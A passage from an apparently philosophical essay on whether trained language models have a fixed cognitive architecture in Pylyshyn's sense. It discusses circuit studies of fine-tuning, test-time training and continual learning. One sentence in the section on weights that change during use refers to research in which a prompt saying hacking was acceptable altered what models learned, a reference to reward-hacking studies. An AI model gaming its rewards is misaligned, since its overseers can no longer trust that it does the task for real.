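Random sets of heads got almost nothing right. The 72 heads also worked the same way in all four models, by passing along the position of the right box in the text. Training on arithmetic made them better at this and brought in more heads. A fresh search in the two models trained on arithmetic found circuits of 175 heads, which included roughly all of the original ones.

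*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar result for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Fine-tuning strengthened the components that already did the task and led other components to perform the same functions, but it produced no new method, even after longer training.

Both studies used tasks that the models could already do to some extent. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) examines five mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning made a large difference, and finds that new circuits do appear. The connections between components changed more than the components themselves. This could mean that training builds new programs from old operations, which would fit Pylyshyn's view well. But a component in the same position may compute something different once its inputs change, so researchers would have to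 check what each one computes before and after fine-tuning.

Surviving retraining doesn't by itself make a circuit part of the architecture, since a model that knows the capital of France presumably still knows it after training on arithmetic. The 72 heads are better candidates than a stored fact because they work for any object in any box, as a general operation should. The four models in this study had only about 7 billion weights each, so larger models may not keep their circuits in the same way.

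### Weights that change during use

Training and use don't have to be separate stages. In *test-time training*, a system treats the input it has just processed as a training example and adjusts some of its weights before it continues. In *continual learning*, a system keeps such changes from one task to the next.

A system with one weight is enough to show what this does to Pylyshyn's boundary. Suppose it predicts how many crowns a trader will give for a number of marks, by multiplying the marks by a weight w. After each trade, it adds to w half of the error times the number of marks:

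new w = w + 0.5 × (crowns received − w × marks) × marks

If w is 2 and a trader gives 4 crowns for 1 mark, the error is 2 and w becomes 3. After another identical trade, w becomes 3.5. The weight now works like a number in a calculator's register, since it holds the system's current estimate of the exchange rate. The multiplication and the rule for correcting w stay fixed.

Suppose the system also receives a message that the last trader was a cheat. A person would have a reason to ignore that trade, but the rule makes the same correction with or without the message. The rule is therefore impenetrable, at least in a system with no way to use the message.

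A language model can use such messages because the text in its context affects its output, which affects the correction to its weights. This is presumably how a prompt saying that hacking was acceptable changed what Jose and Stastny's models learned. Earlier training can have a similar effect. Anthropic reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of their intended behaviour. What a model learns can depend on the content of what it has read, even though the formula for changing the weights is always the same.

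### Three answers and their costs

One way to fix the boundary is to define the architecture as the update rule together with the operations of the layers. All the weights then count as content, whether they hold a fact or a skill, just as Newell and colleagues count everything Soar learns as knowledge. This also helps explain the reversal failure. Training a model to predict the next token makes "Uriah Hawthorne" more likely after the description, but doesn't directly make the description more likely after the name.

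However, this architecture explains little about how a particular model answers a question. The update rule does nothing while the weights are frozen, so it can't be one of the basic operations that produce the answer. The layer operations do produce it, but they are the same in a model that adds with the Clock method and one that adds with the Pizza method. Developers may also use one update rule to train a model on text and another to reward its behaviour, and the model's architecture would then change partway through training.

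The boundary might instead depend on the time scale. We can treat a riverbed as fixed when explaining a flood, but not when explaining how the valley formed. Similarly, the whole trained network could count as the architecture during one conversation, but over months of further training, only the layer operations, the update rule and perhaps some lasting circuits would count.

This fits Pylyshyn's idea of a fixed point that may change through practice or growth. But it makes a model's knowledge of the capital of France part of its architecture during a conversation, and we have already seen that the speed of a change doesn't show whether it is a change of knowledge. It also works badly for a system that adjusts its weights after every token, because its weights are never fixed during use.

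A better version would define the architecture relative to what we want to explain, and count as fixed whatever the explanation has to take for granted. Pylyshyn already treated primitive operations as relative to a theory. He also held that each process has exactly one cognitive architecture. We can still accept this if training a model and answering a question are different processes. But when a system learns as it answers, learning and answering are parts of one process, and we would have to give up Pylyshyn's claim or find a level that stays fixed throughout.

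The remaining possibility is that a trained network has no determinate architecture. The same implanted fact can serve as a premise in an estimate, play no part when the model criticises a text, and work only as an association during later training. If nothing in the network separates knowledge from the operations that use it, there may be no definite answer to which of the two has changed.

This position is hard to accept because, without a definite set of basic operations, we couldn't say whether two networks use the same algorithm. Yet researchers have found good evidence that some networks add by different methods and that four versions of Llama track objects by the same method. Unclear cases also don't rule out clear ones. Fine-tuning a model on documents about the village changes neither how the tokeniser divides "Wednesday" nor how a layer calculates a weighted sum. The unclear cases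 concern what training has put into the weights, where a habit, a fact and a general method can all depend on the same numbers.
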